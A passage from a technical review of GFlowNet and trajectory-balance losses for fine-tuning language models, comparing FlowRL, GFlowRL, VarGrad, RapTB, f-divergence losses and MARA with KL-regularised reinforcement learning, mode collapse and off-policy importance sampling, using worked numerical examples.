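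Bartoldson and colleagues do without a network. If the policy matched the target, every residual would be zero, and every response would imply the same value of log Z, namely r/β − log(π/π_ref). Before that point the implied values disagree, and the method, called VarGrad, uses their average over the K responses to the prompt:

log Ẑ(x) = (1/K) Σ [ r(x, y)/β − log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) ]

In the batch above, the implied values are 0.34, 0.34, 1.31 and 2, and their average is 0.99. The loss is now the variance of the implied values, so training brings them closer together.

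This quantity isn't an accurate estimate of log Z until training has nearly finished. On the policy's own samples, its expected value is log Z − KL(π‖π*), which is too low unless the policy has reached the target. In the example, it is 0.60 at the start of training and 0.89 for the policy in the table, compared with a true value of 1.07. The estimate still works because the loss needs only a common reference point for comparing the responses. Zhu and colleagues note that the training of the reasoning model Kimi k1.5 uses the average reward of the sampled responses in place of the normalising constant. The two averages are equal, apart from the factor 1/β, when the policy still equals the reference model.

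A batch average needs at least two different responses, because the residual is always zero when there is only one. The loss still gives a signal when all the responses are equally good. If the batch had contained B twice and C twice, the residuals would be 0.35 for B and −0.35 for C, and the update would shift probability from B to C. GRPO without its KL penalty would make no update from that batch, because every response's reward would equal the group's mean.

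GFlowRL also averages over the group, but it computes the average with the policy that generated the responses and holds that average fixed in the gradient. Holding the average fixed makes no difference by itself, because residuals measured from their own average sum to zero, which cancels any gradient through the average. The two methods differ only once the policy has changed since generating the responses, or when the program reweights or clips the residuals.

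Liu and colleagues report that a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 23.02% on six mathematics benchmarks before training. It averaged 25.34% after training with a constant log Z, 29.53% with Flow of Reasoning's shared number, and 40.92% with GFlowRL. They also report that a loss built on the variance of the implied log Z values barely improved the model. But with equal weights and no clipping, that loss has the same gradient as one using GFlowRL's fixed average. GFlowRL's gain over the variance loss must therefore come from its other parts or from differences in tuning.

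### The case against learning Z

Liu and colleagues argue that a learned Z is poorly suited to how developers train language models. The policy starts with billions of trained parameters and needs only small changes, while the network for Z starts from random weights and has to learn a complicated function of the prompt in the same few hundred updates. They argue that its output is close to noise for most of that time. The network also needs its own optimiser memory and has to stay synchronised across machines.

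Their evidence includes the training log that Zhu and colleagues published for FlowRL. The log records the gradient norm, the overall size of the gradient, at each of 421 steps. The norm exceeded 10⁶ at 55 of those steps (13%), first at step 106, and reached a maximum of 9.6 × 10¹⁶. Its median over the other 366 steps was still about 1,100. GRPO's norm averaged 0.24 and GFlowRL's 0.07, and neither went above 6.2.

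This run was clearly unstable, but the log does not show that Z was the cause. Liu and colleagues attribute the instability to the unbounded contribution of log Z. But in a separate test, they replaced the learned value with random noise of mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1, chosen to match the network's normal output. FlowRL's reward term is ±15 when half of the responses in a group are correct. An error of about 1 in log Z could hardly increase a residual of that size a thousandfold, let alone by ten orders of magnitude. The spikes may instead come from the gradient of the new network's own weights, or from a few responses whose probability under the policy had fallen sharply.

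The damage from a spike also depends on how the optimiser handles it. Liu and colleagues list a cap of 1 on the gradient norm among their settings. Under such a cap, a gradient of 10¹⁶ produces an update no larger than a gradient of 10 would, although its direction may be useless. This would explain how FlowRL could still train a model that beat GRPO on average. The practical argument against the network is stronger than the diagnosis. A batch average takes almost no extra computation, since the program has already computed everything in it, and Liu and colleagues report that FlowRL failed to converge on several larger or noisier tasks where GFlowRL trained normally.

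### Dividing by length changes the target

FlowRL and GFlowRL both divide the log-probabilities by the response's length, |y|, to keep long responses from dominating the loss. A response's log-probability is a sum over its tokens, and Zhu and colleagues found that without this division, the gradients exploded with responses of up to about 8,000 tokens.

It also changes which policy has zero loss. Setting the new residual to zero and solving for the policy gives

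π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp( |y| × ( r(x, y)/β − c ) )

where c is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Liu and colleagues derive this formula in an appendix. If all responses have the same length L, it is the usual target with β/L in place of β. If the lengths differ, responses whose r/β lies above c gain probability with length, and those below c lose it. The three-response example shows both effects at β = 0.5.

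| Loss | A (wrong) | B (right) | C (right) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No division by length | 0.24 | 0.51 | 0.25 |
| Divided by length, all responses 2 tokens | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.32 |
| Divided by length, C 4 tokens, others 2 | 0.03 | 0.45 | 0.52 |

When C is twice as long as B, it overtakes B, even though the two have equal rewards and the reference model assigns B twice the probability of C.

Liu and colleagues call the bias toward certain lengths mild, because lengths vary only modestly within a group on reasoning tasks. This is plausible for long responses. If the reference model answers correctly 30% of the time and β is small, a correct response 10% longer than the others gains only about 13% relative to them. The bias grows on harder prompts and with larger differences in length.

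The sharpening is strong. At 1,000 tokens, FlowRL's β of 1/15 acts like 1/15,000. A target that sharp is practically the filtered model, and Dymetman warned that in this regime a real network may concentrate on a few answers. A few hundred small updates will also leave the policy far from that target. We therefore can't explain any diversity these methods show in practice by saying that the policy has reached the distribution in the formula.

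Another problem is that GFlowRL's published equations use two different scales. The batch average sums the log-probabilities over all tokens, while the residual divides them by length. Bartoldson and colleagues use sums in both places, and FlowRL's network can learn Z on whatever scale the residual has.

If all of the policy's own samples have length L, GFlowRL's average residual over them is −(1 − 1/L) × KL(π‖π_ref), because the rewards cancel. For responses longer than one token, this average is zero only if the policy is identical to the reference model, so no other policy can bring all the residuals to zero under the loss as printed. The proof that GFlowRL has the right target covers only the loss without division by length, where the two scales agree.

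The mismatch quickly becomes large. For example, GFlowRL sets β = 1/8. If responses are 1,000 tokens long, half of them are right, and each has a log-probability 0.02 per token higher than under the reference model, the total difference is 20 per response. The printed average uses this total, so it is 4 − 20 = −16, and the residuals are about −24 for right answers and −16 for wrong ones. Because both are negative, the loss pushes up the probability of both kinds of answer. If the average also used the per-token logarithm, the residuals would be −4 and +4, which would push right answers up and wrong ones down, as intended. Since Liu and colleagues report stable training and good results, their code probably uses the same scale in both places.

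### Clipping the flow gap

GFlowRL limits how far any one response can move the policy. It splits the residual into two parts. The flow gap g is the residual under the policy that generated the response, π_old, and the remainder measures how far the policy has moved since then:

δ(y) = g(y) + (1/|y|) log( π(y|x) / π_old(y|x) )

The program clips the gap g to the range from −ε_low to +ε_high before it squares the sum. At the first update after sampling, the remainder is zero, so the clipped gap alone scales the gradient. Once the policy matches the target, every gap is zero, so clipping has no effect.

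Because ε_low is smaller than ε_high, clipping leaves less room to push up correct answers that the policy writes too rarely. These answers have a high reward and a low probability, so their gap is negative and the tighter bound applies. Liu and colleagues give the opposite explanation, that the asymmetry leaves more room to push up correct solutions that the policy rarely samples early in training. Clipping the batch averages from the first table to the range from −0.2 to 0.28 reduces A's residual from 0.66 to 0.28, while B's and C's shrink from −0.31 and −1.01 to −0.2. The push away from the wrong answer, A, is then larger than the push toward either correct one, and B and C receive the same push, although C is much further below its target.

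The range in that calculation comes from the clip ratios in the paper's list of settings. If the experiments used those values for the flow gap, nearly every response would hit a bound. With β = 1/8, rewards of 0 and 1, and a policy still close to the reference model, the gap is about −8(1 − p) for right answers and 8p for wrong ones, where p is the fraction of the group that is right. In a group of 16 with at least one right and one wrong answer, both gaps are at least 0.5 in size. All right answers would then get one fixed push and all wrong answers another, regardless of their probabilities under the target, which is close to a plain reward-based update. This would explain why the average accuracy stayed between 36.4% and 38.2% as Liu and colleagues varied 1/β from 1 to 15, since a larger reward term has no effect once the gap is beyond the bounds.

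Clipping seems to help. Removing it lowered average accuracy on the mathematics benchmarks from 40.92% to 37.02% and raised the mean gradient norm from 0.095 to 0.601. The difference in accuracy may be overstated, however, because the two runs may have differed in length. Liu and colleagues say that all their ablations (tests that remove or change one component) ran for 100 steps, but 40.92% is also the score of their main run, whose listed schedule extends to 300 steps. In the 100-step test of β, the same method with its usual β scored 38.2%. If the run without clipping also stopped at 100 steps, the fair difference is about 1.2 points instead of 3.9.

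### Which tokens get the credit

Trajectory balance has high variance for text too, because every token in a response shares one residual, even if the response went wrong only at the end.

Suppose again that A and B begin with "Yes" and C with "No". The policy from the first table starts with "Yes" 90% of the time, compared with 75% for the target, so training should make "Yes" less likely. But each response that starts with "Yes" pushes this token down by 0.73 if it is A and up by 0.24 if it is B. The average push is 0.30 downward, with a standard deviation of 0.48. The noise exceeds the signal even though only two endings can follow "Yes", and a real response has thousands of later tokens that can change the result.

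Hu and colleagues use a version of subtrajectory balance that gives more local feedback. They start from the fact that a language model can stop after any token. Every prefix followed by a stop token is then a finished text with a reward of its own. If F(s) is the flow through prefix s, the share that stops there must equal that reward, so F(s) × π(stop|s) = R(s), where R(s) is the reward for stopping at s. The flow is therefore R(s)/π(stop|s), which contains only known quantities. Putting this into the subtrajectory condition for a prefix s_i and a longer prefix s_j gives

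[ R(s_i) / π(stop|s_i) ] × π(s_i→…→s_j) = R(s_j) / π(stop|s_j)

The middle factor is the probability of the tokens between the two prefixes. The loss sums the squared differences of the logarithms over all pairs of prefixes. It needs neither Z nor a separate network for flows.

Suppose the text "Yes" has reward 2 and its only continuation, "Yes, always", has reward 6. The flow through "Yes" is 8, so the model should stop there with probability 1/4 and continue with probability 3/4. Both sides of the condition then equal 6, since (2 ÷ 1/4) × 3/4 = 6. Hu and colleagues point out that, for sequences, this loss is equivalent to path consistency, an earlier objective from reinforcement learning with a bonus for randomness.

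The method needs a sensible reward for unfinished text. Hu and colleagues have one because their reward is a language model's probability for a passage, which is defined wherever the passage stops. A checker for mathematics problems gives little information about a half-finished solution.

Wang, Lu and Wang (2026), in *Rooted Absorbed Prefix Trajectory Balance with Submodular Replay for GFlowNet Training*, identify two failures that arise with these losses. The first is prefix collapse, in which the policy nearly always opens in the same way, so its responses differ only toward the end. The paper attributes this to the noisy signal for early tokens and to replay buffers that favour high rewards. A few successful responses dominate the updates, and many of them share an opening, so training reinforces that opening repeatedly and others only rarely.

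The other failure is length bias, where the policy generates texts that are systematically too short or too long. Wang and colleagues trace it to how the subtrajectory loss uses stopping probabilities. In a response of n tokens, each prefix's stopping probability appears in n of the squared terms, and those terms can have conflicting gradients with respect to it. The network can then reduce its loss by adjusting when it stops instead of improving which tokens it generates.

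The proposed remedy, RapTB, keeps the ordinary trajectory-balance loss and adds a term that gives feedback on each prefix. Let Δ_k be the trajectory-balance residual if the response had stopped after k tokens. The added term uses the differences Δ_k − Δ_0, which compare each prefix with the empty text. Both residuals contain log Z, so it cancels. A response of n tokens has n such differences, compared with n(n+1)/2 terms in the subtrajectory loss. RapTB also blocks the added term's gradient through the stopping probabilities, so that the term can't cause the drift in length.

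Prefixes still need useful rewards, and RapTB borrows them from later in the same response. Let u_j be the task's reward for stopping after j tokens. The borrowed reward for prefix k is a weighted average of two quantities:

u_k^max = the largest of u_k, u_{k+1}, …, u_n

u_k^soft = (1/b) log Σ exp( b u_j − b ρ (j − k) ), summed over j from k to n

The second is a smoothed maximum in which b sets the smoothness and ρ discounts rewards that come much later. In one test task, the model must write an arithmetic expression that equals 24. If it writes "6 × 4", only the complete expression earns a reward, but the maximum gives the prefix "6" full credit because it led to a correct expression. This makes the signal for early tokens denser and less noisy, but it relies on the one continuation the policy sampled, whereas the true flow through "6" depends on all possible continuations.

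The borrowed rewards therefore pull the policy away from the exact target. Wang and colleagues prove that the best policy under the combined loss has a trajectory-balance loss of at most η times the extra term's value at the exact target, where η is the weight of the extra term. This bound goes to zero as η does, but its size at a practical η can't be computed without already knowing the target policy. It also covers only the loss on the policy's own samples, which can be low even if the policy never writes some good responses.

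In tests on molecules written as text and on the arithmetic task, Wang and colleagues found that models trained with trajectory balance quickly came to produce responses with shared openings, and that the point at which responses ended drifted under the subtrajectory loss. RapTB reduced both problems. The main results combine RapTB with a new rule for the replay buffer, which keeps a set of responses with high rewards, varied content and a range of lengths. This rule also directly counters both problems, so the combined results don't show how much of the improvement comes from the loss.

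## Is this different from reinforcement learning with a KL penalty?

Trajectory balance has the same target distribution as reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. When a policy trains on its own samples, the average update is also the same up to a constant factor, and the methods differ only in how noisy each update is. They differ more when the samples come from another policy.

### The gradient identity

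With the true Z, the residual δ(y) is log π(y|x) − log π*(y|x). Reverse KL is its average over the policy's samples:

KL(π‖π*) = Σ π(y|x) δ(y)

A change in the policy's weights affects both factors, so the product rule gives two sums:

∇KL(π‖π*) = Σ δ(y) ∇π(y|x) + Σ π(y|x) ∇log π(y|x)

Since ∇log π is ∇π divided by π, each term of the second sum is just ∇π(y|x). The probabilities always add up to one, so these terms add up to zero. The same substitution in the first sum leaves

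∇KL(π‖π*) = E[ δ(y) ∇log π(y|x) ], with y drawn from π

For a single response, the gradient of half the squared residual, ½δ(y)², is δ(y) ∇log π(y|x). Its average over the policy's own samples is the gradient of the reverse KL to the target. *GFlowNets and variational inference* (Whitammer, Lahlou and colleagues, 2022) proves this identity for GFlowNets in general, including those with several routes to each object.

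The identity holds only if the program draws the responses first and then differentiates the loss as if they were fixed. Fawkes and Hartford point out that under this procedure, the more obvious way to code a KL penalty, averaging log(π/π_ref) over the samples, has an expected gradient of zero, so the penalty does nothing on average. They credit Tang and Munos (2025) with noticing that many open-source implementations made this mistake. Averaging half the squared logarithm instead gives the correct gradient.

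To connect this to the policy gradient, recall that J(π) = β [log Z(x) − KL(π‖π*)]. The gradient of J is therefore −β times the gradient above, and writing out the residual gives

∇J = E[ ( r − β log(π/π_ref) − β log Z ) ∇log π ]

This is REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient method, with the KL penalty subtracted from each response's reward. The term β log Z acts as a baseline, which is subtracted from every reward to reduce noise.

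### Any constant averages out

Adding a constant to every residual leaves the average on-policy update unchanged, because the average of ∇log π is zero. In the three-response example, with β = 0.5 and policy probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the residuals of A, B and C are 0.73, −0.24 and −0.93. If log Z is 0 instead of its true value of 1.07, they become −0.34, −1.31 and −2.00. The update now pushes up every sampled response, even the wrong answer A, but it pushes B and C up more strongly. If the policy has one adjustable score per response, the average gradient for A's score is 0.28 in both cases, so A becomes less likely at the same average rate. But the gradient's standard deviation across samples rises from 0.13 to 0.46.

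Whitammer and colleagues show that training log Z on the squared loss amounts to using a running average as the baseline, while policy-gradient methods often use the average of the current batch. When training is on-policy and there is no backward policy to learn, this difference in baseline is the only one between trajectory balance and a policy gradient on reverse KL.

The choice of baseline still affects noise. Once the policy matches the target, every residual is zero, so each sample's gradient is zero, as is the average. REINFORCE with a poor baseline remains noisy at that point. The paper that introduced trajectory balance showed that its gradient has lower variance near the optimum than the plain REINFORCE estimate. *On Divergence Measures for Training GFlowNets* (2024) starts from the same identity but suggests minimising the KL divergence directly on-policy, which avoids having to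 estimate Z.

The identity also helps interpret the test in which Liu and colleagues replaced FlowRL's learned log Z with random noise. Average accuracy on the six mathematics benchmarks was 36.19% with noise and about 35.6% with the learned value. They conclude that the log Z network had learned almost nothing useful, since removing an informative normaliser should have sharply reduced accuracy.

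That conclusion doesn't follow if training is close to on-policy. A random number drawn independently of the response averages out just as a constant does, so replacing even a perfect Z with random numbers would have left the average update unchanged. The test could hardly have distinguished a network that had learned Z from one that hadn't. The noise should also have added little variance, since it is small next to FlowRL's reward term. The result supports dropping the network, but it doesn't show what the network had learned.

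The cancellation is only approximate in FlowRL because its samples can be slightly stale and it divides log-probabilities by response length. With that division, a constant c in the residual contributes c times the gradient of the average of 1/|y|, so a positive constant weakly favours longer responses. The comparison is also noisy. Random noise raised accuracy on the AMC23 benchmark from 54.5% to 62.7% and lowered it on Minerva from 31.4% to 26.3%. A difference of half a point in the average means little when single benchmarks move this much.

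### The constant matters when another policy wrote the samples

Suppose the samples come from a behaviour policy μ. If the value used for log Z is too high by c, the average gradient gains an extra term, c times the average of ∇log π over μ's samples. That average is no longer zero, and it points in the direction that makes μ's samples more likely, which is the direction ordinary supervised training on them would follow. As a result, the policy partly imitates μ's samples when log Z is too low and partly avoids them when it is too high.

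For example, suppose the reference model generates the samples, so A, B and C appear with frequencies 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, while the current policy still has 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. With the true log Z, the average update pushes A's score down by 0.33, B's up by 0.20 and C's up by 0.13. With log Z set to 0, it pushes A down by only 0.11 and B down by 0.02, although B is correct and still below its target. The reference model generates B less often than the policy does, so imitating it lowers B's probability. Independent noise in log Z would still average out here, but an error in its mean would not. Liu and colleagues' result therefore doesn't justify using random noise with a large replay buffer.

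With such samples, a policy gradient on reverse KL needs to multiply each sample's gradient by the importance ratio, which usually makes the estimate very noisy, as *Generative Flow Networks* (2025) explains. Trajectory balance can use these samples without the ratio, which is its main practical difference from REINFORCE with a KL penalty. Its average update is then not the gradient of reverse KL, but the loss still has its minimum at π*, provided that μ can produce every response that π* can.

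### Earlier methods with the same loss

Reinforcement learning already had an off-policy loss of this kind. In 2017, Nachum and colleagues introduced path consistency learning for reinforcement learning with an entropy bonus, a reward for randomness. Under the best policy, the reward collected along any stretch of a trajectory, plus the bonus, equals the difference between the estimated values of its first and last states. The loss is the square of the gap between these two quantities. In 2018, Nachum and colleagues published Trust-PCL, which replaces the entropy bonus with a KL penalty to a reference policy.

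Deleu, Nouri and colleagues (2025), in *Relative Trajectory Balance is equivalent to Trust-PCL*, show that Trust-PCL is the same as the trajectory-balance loss used for fine-tuning. Multiplying the residual by −β gives

−β δ(y) = r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) − β log Z(x)

This is the Trust-PCL residual, with β log Z(x) as the estimated value of the prompt. For samples from any policy, the two squared losses differ only by the factor β². This equivalence is stronger than the gradient identity, which holds only on-policy and on average.

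Deleu and colleagues also describe work by Tiapkin and colleagues (2024) and an earlier paper of their own on graphs where several routes lead to each object. On these graphs, GFlowNet losses also have counterparts in reinforcement learning with an entropy bonus, but only after the rewards are corrected to prevent the over-counting described earlier.

| Earlier framework | What coincides | Conditions |
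|---|---|---|
| Path consistency learning | The subtrajectory loss | One route to each object, entropy bonus |
| Trust-PCL | The whole trajectory-balance loss, up to β² | Step rewards add up to the response's reward; samples from any policy |
| Reinforcement learning with an entropy bonus | GFlowNet losses in general | With several routes, log P_B added to the rewards |
| Variational inference on reverse KL | The average gradient for the forward policy | On-policy samples |

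The last equivalence doesn't extend to a backward policy trained on the same samples. Whitammer and colleagues show that the average gradient for that policy is not the gradient of a KL divergence. This doesn't affect text generation, which needs no backward policy.

The equivalences help explain an apparent failure of reinforcement learning. Venkatraman and colleagues (2024) proposed relative trajectory balance for fine-tuning diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. In a two-dimensional test, the starting model was an even mixture of 25 Gaussian bumps, and the target gave the bumps different weights. Relative trajectory balance recovered the target, while REINFORCE with a KL penalty appeared to miss some of the bumps.

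Deleu and colleagues traced this to a confusion between two meanings of "reward". A GFlowNet's R corresponds to the exponential of the reward in reinforcement learning. The REINFORCE run had received R as its reward, and the penalty formula exponentiated it again. If the original rewards are all zero or negative and β = 1, the resulting weights can differ by a factor of at most e, about 2.7, however bad an output is. With the correct reward, REINFORCE matched the target as accurately as relative trajectory balance did.

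The corrected run also used importance weights to learn from the same exploratory samples as the method it was compared with, so it doesn't show that plain on-policy REINFORCE would have been enough. Deleu and colleagues expect Trust-PCL, and therefore relative trajectory balance, to have clearer benefits on harder tasks.

The same loss can also end up maximising reward. Fawkes and Hartford note that the training of the Kimi K2 language model replaced the fixed reference model in this loss with the policy that generated the responses. If each round reached its target exactly, it would multiply the response probabilities by exp(r/β), up to normalisation. Five rounds at β = 0.5 would then have the same effect as one round at β = 0.1, and further rounds would push the policy toward producing only the highest-reward responses.

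### Mode-seeking at the optimum and during training

Liu and colleagues write that minimising reverse KL to the target encourages a policy to cover all high-reward modes in proportion, and present FlowRL and GFlowRL as applications of this principle. Fawkes and Hartford describe the same squared loss, but write that models trained with it typically collapse onto relatively few modes because it inherits reverse KL's mode-seeking behaviour.

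Liu and colleagues' claim is about the optimum. A policy that reaches the target has a reverse KL of zero and covers everything the target covers. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) explain in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that the usual picture, in which reverse KL favors a single mode, comes from models too simple to match their targets. A single Gaussian can't fit two separate bumps, so it settles on one under reverse KL and spreads over both under forward KL. A model that can give every outcome its own probability can match the target under either. Language models are far more flexible than a single Gaussian, so we can't infer from the Gaussian example how they will behave.

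The loss used by Liu and colleagues contains the reference model, so its target keeps the reference model's preferences among correct answers. This differs from the target in their stated principle, which is proportional to the exponentiated reward alone and makes all correct answers equally likely.

Fawkes and Hartford's claim is better understood as a claim about training. A real run stops after a few hundred steps, and on-policy it can only learn from responses that the policy still generates. Suppose the policy has drifted to 0.24, 0.759 and 0.001 for A, B and C, while the target is still 0.24, 0.51 and 0.25. C's residual is −5.53, which gives a strong push whenever C is sampled, but that happens only once in a thousand samples. The average push on C's score is therefore only 0.006, compared with 0.11 when C had a probability of 0.1, so the policy recovers more slowly even though it is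 further from the target.

The source of the samples can matter as much as the divergence. If the reference model generated the batch, C would make up a tenth of it and the average push would be about 0.55. So training with a GFlowNet loss can escape this trap by using off-policy samples, but on-policy it is as prone to the trap as training with a policy gradient.

### Losses that follow other divergences

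Fawkes and Hartford change the loss instead. They start from f-divergences, a family that includes both directions of KL:

D_f(π‖π*) = average of f( π(y|x) / π*(y|x) ) over samples y from π*

where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. On the policy's own samples, the gradient of this divergence is the average of f′(π/π*) ∇log π. Since π/π* equals exp(δ), a loss has this average gradient if its slope at δ is f′(exp(δ)), up to a constant. Fawkes and Hartford choose the constant so that the slope is zero when δ is zero, and integrate:

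L_f(δ) = ∫₀^δ [ f′(eᵗ) − f′(1) ] dt

The function f(u) = u log u, which corresponds to reverse KL, gives ½δ², the trajectory-balance loss. Conversely, any strictly convex loss on δ with its minimum at zero corresponds to some f-divergence. All these losses still have their minimum at π* on off-policy samples with enough coverage.

Most of their experiments use a family with a single adjustable number, α. The slope of the loss is

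L_α′(δ) = ( exp((α − 1)δ) − 1 ) / (α − 1)

and it approaches δ as α approaches 1. The policy that has almost stopped writing C shows how much α matters.

| α | Divergence | Push from one sample of C | Average push on C's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Forward KL | 252 | 0.252 |
| 0.5 | Hellinger | 30 | 0.030 |
| 1 | Reverse KL (trajectory balance) | 5.5 | 0.006 |
| 2 | Pearson χ² | 1.0 | 0.001 |

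On average, forward KL pushes C up about 40 times as hard as trajectory balance does, but it does so through one very large update per thousand samples. If a run never samples C, no choice of α will recover it. Low values of α therefore reduce the risk of collapse but increase the risk of instability.

Fawkes and Hartford first tested the losses on a two-dimensional version of the GFlowNet grid, with a mode in each of the four corners. The forward KL and Hellinger losses found more modes than trajectory balance, and sooner, while the Pearson loss stayed at the first mode it found.

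They then trained SynFlowNets on three tasks. SynFlowNets are GFlowNets that build only molecules chemists could plausibly synthesise. Training was stable only with α much closer to 1. An α of 0.75 gave more varied molecules than trajectory balance, and an α of 1.2 led to mode collapse. Raising α from 0.75 to 1.2 during training gave the best result, because it first spreads the policy out and then concentrates it on high rewards.

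Trajectory balance can miss a uniform target in practice. When a diffusion model for handwritten digits was trained with it to generate all the even digits, the model produced too many 0s and 6s. Models trained with other losses in the family sampled the digits more uniformly.

Fawkes and Hartford also trained language models, Qwen 2.5 with 3 to 14 billion parameters and OLMo 2 with 7 billion, on two sets of math problems, GSM8K and MATH. They used samples that were 50 updates old and ran each configuration for 300 steps with three random seeds. The losses again traded reward against entropy, which measures how spread out the policy's probabilities are, and the mode-covering losses kept entropy higher. An improved version of PPO gave inconsistent results across models, which Fawkes and Hartford attribute to its instability on old samples.

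This is weaker evidence about diversity than the grid result, because higher entropy can come from different wordings of one solution. The gradient identity also doesn't apply to samples this old, so the link between each loss and its divergence is empirical here.

The language-model losses were also more similar than their names suggest. With rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.005, the target's weights can reach e²⁰⁰, so an exponential loss would overflow. Fawkes and Hartford therefore use a tempered loss, L_f(βδ)/β. Substituting this into the slope formula changes α to 1 + β(α − 1), apart from a constant factor. At β = 0.005, "forward KL" becomes the loss for α = 0.995, which is close to reverse KL (α = 1). For a correct response with βδ = −0.5, the tempered forward KL, reverse KL and Pearson losses give pushes of 0.65, 0.50 and 0.39, with much smaller gaps than in the table. The experiment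 therefore provides little evidence about what an untempered forward KL would do to a language model.

### When the target itself is narrow

As the opening section explained, even a policy that matches its target is only as diverse as that target. GX-Chen and colleagues work out how narrow the target can be from the ratio of two responses' target probabilities, in which Z cancels:

log( π*(y₁) / π*(y₂) ) = log( π_ref(y₁) / π_ref(y₂) ) + ( r(y₁) − r(y₂) ) / β

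If two responses are equally likely under the reference model, a difference of 0.1 in reward at β = 0.001 makes the higher-reward response about 10⁴³ times as probable as the other. If two responses have equal rewards, the formula keeps the ratio of their probabilities under the reference model, as in the three-response example. *SAGE* (2026) notes that rare correct solutions therefore stay rare.

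*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses the same formula to prove that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse, because every response the reference model can write keeps a probability above zero. This result holds even if a response's probability is only 10⁻⁴³. GX-Chen and colleagues' standard is more useful, because they call a distribution multimodal only if all high-reward responses have high probability.

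Replacing the penalty with a forward KL to the reference model doesn't solve the problem. GX-Chen and colleagues show that this changes the target distribution, but the new target still keeps the reference model's ratio between equally good answers. This replacement also differs from Fawkes and Hartford's loss, which minimises forward KL to the target distribution rather than to the reference model.

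In one experiment, GX-Chen and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer either 1 or 2, with a reward of 1 for both. Across a range of β, the trained model gave only one of the answers in all but one run. In most cases that answer was 1, which the original model was already more likely to give.

The target explains the preference for 1, but it doesn't fully explain the collapse. With equal rewards, a run that matched the target exactly would keep the original model's ratio of 1s to 2s, so it would give almost all 1s only if the original model almost never answered 2. Any run that settled on 2 would have moved away from the target. Chance differences that grew during training probably contributed. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes reward maximisation as pulling toward collapse and the KL penalty as merely opposing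 that pull.

GX-Chen and colleagues' remedy, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), changes the target. In each batch, it picks the response that the reference model finds most likely among those above a reward threshold, called the anchor z. Every other response y above the threshold then receives the reward

r̄(y) = r(z) + β [ log π_ref(y) − log π_ref(z) ] × (−1)

so a good response earns more the less likely the reference model finds it. In the three-response example at β = 0.5, B is the anchor and C's reward rises from 1 to about 1.35. The target becomes 0.19, 0.40 and 0.40, with B and C equally likely.

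On the task with two answers, many MARA runs gave 1 and 2 about equally often. The gains were less clear when a 1.7-billion-parameter model answered open-ended questions. It gave an average of 3.88 distinct kinds of answer after training with a standard policy gradient, 4.14 with MARA and a reverse KL penalty, and 4.62 with MARA and a forward KL penalty, with standard errors of about 0.25. A measure of diversity in meaning did not improve, and all the trained models scored below the original model on it.

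Making all good responses equally likely also has a drawback when the responses are long. The number 2 was a good answer that had low probability under the reference model, but many texts have low probability because they are bad. The reference model's probabilities reflect fluency as well as a preference for certain solutions, and MARA cancels both among responses above the threshold. If the checker evaluates only the final answer, a garbled derivation that happens to end correctly therefore earns a larger bonus than a clear one.

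## Training on text that older or other policies produced

Trajectory balance differs from a policy gradient mainly when a different policy, such as an older version of the model, generated the samples. Most large training runs learn from responses generated a few updates earlier, and some deliberately use responses from hundreds of updates earlier.

### Why developers use old samples

Generating responses is slow, and an on-policy method can't start its next update until the longest response in the batch is complete. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Asynchrony*, point out that response lengths have a long tail, which leaves many processors idle while a few responses finish. Asynchronous training avoids this wait by having some processors generate continuously with a slightly older copy of the policy while others update the current one.

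Reusing old samples also helps when good ones are rare. If a policy solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, an on-policy method learns from that solution once and then discards it. A replay buffer stores the solution so the policy can train on it many times.

Training is slightly off-policy even when a developer intends it to be on-policy. Ritter, Oertell and colleagues (2026) explain in *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* that fast generation programs such as vLLM use different numerical routines from the training program, so the two can give the same text different probabilities even when their weights are identical.

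Developers choose short delays for ordinary use. Prime Intellect, whose PRIME-RL software supports training over the Internet, notes that a one-step delay is enough to keep both generation and training running without pause if they take equally long. PRIME-RL defaults to two steps, which leaves time to send the new weights to distant machines. Asynchronous training is now common enough that Hugging Face's *Keep the Tokens Flowing* compares sixteen open-source libraries designed around it on seven points, including how they manage staleness.

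### How importance ratios multiply

To correct a policy gradient for samples from a behaviour policy μ, the program multiplies each response's contribution by the importance ratio

w(y) = π(y|x) / μ(y|x)

In the three-response example, suppose the reference model generated the samples, so A, B and C appear with frequencies 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, while the current policy gives them probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. The ratios of current to reference probability are about 0.71, 2 and 1. Multiplying each frequency by its ratio gives the current policy's probabilities, so the weighted average is correct.

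The ratio for a long response can be very large or very small because it is the product of the ratios for its tokens. If the current policy gives each token a probability 1% higher than μ did, the ratio after 1,000 tokens is 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 21,000. If each probability is 1% lower, the ratio is about 0.00004. In a batch with one response of the first kind and a hundred of the second, the update depends almost entirely on the first.

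Effective sample size (ESS) measures this loss. For a batch with ratios w₁, …, w_B it is

ESS = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

Four responses with equal ratios have an effective sample size (ESS) of 4. If one of them has a ratio of 21,000 and the other three have ratios of 1, the ESS is barely above 1. Huang and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, the estimated gradient has about the same variance as one computed from an on-policy batch of size ESS.

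Real token ratios fall both above and below 1, but the effective sample size (ESS) still shrinks quickly as responses get longer. If the logarithms of the token ratios vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.05, their sum over 1,000 tokens has a variance of 2.5, and the ESS is roughly e^−2.5 of the batch, or 8%. Over 4,000 tokens the variance is 10, and it would take about 22,000 old responses to match one fresh one. The same small change per token therefore reduces the ESS far more for a reasoning model that writes long solutions than for a model that writes short summaries.

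### What truncation and clipping give up

The usual remedy is to limit the ratios. Truncated importance sampling replaces w with the smaller of w and a cap c, which limits the variance but biases the average. Suppose μ generated a response once in 1,000 samples and the current policy generates it once in 10. Its ratio is 100, but a cap of 8 makes it count as if the current policy generated it 0.8% of the time instead of 10%. Truncation therefore gives too little weight to responses that training has recently made much more likely. In a 1,000-token response, the ratio reaches 8 if the probability of each token rises by an average of only about 0.2%.

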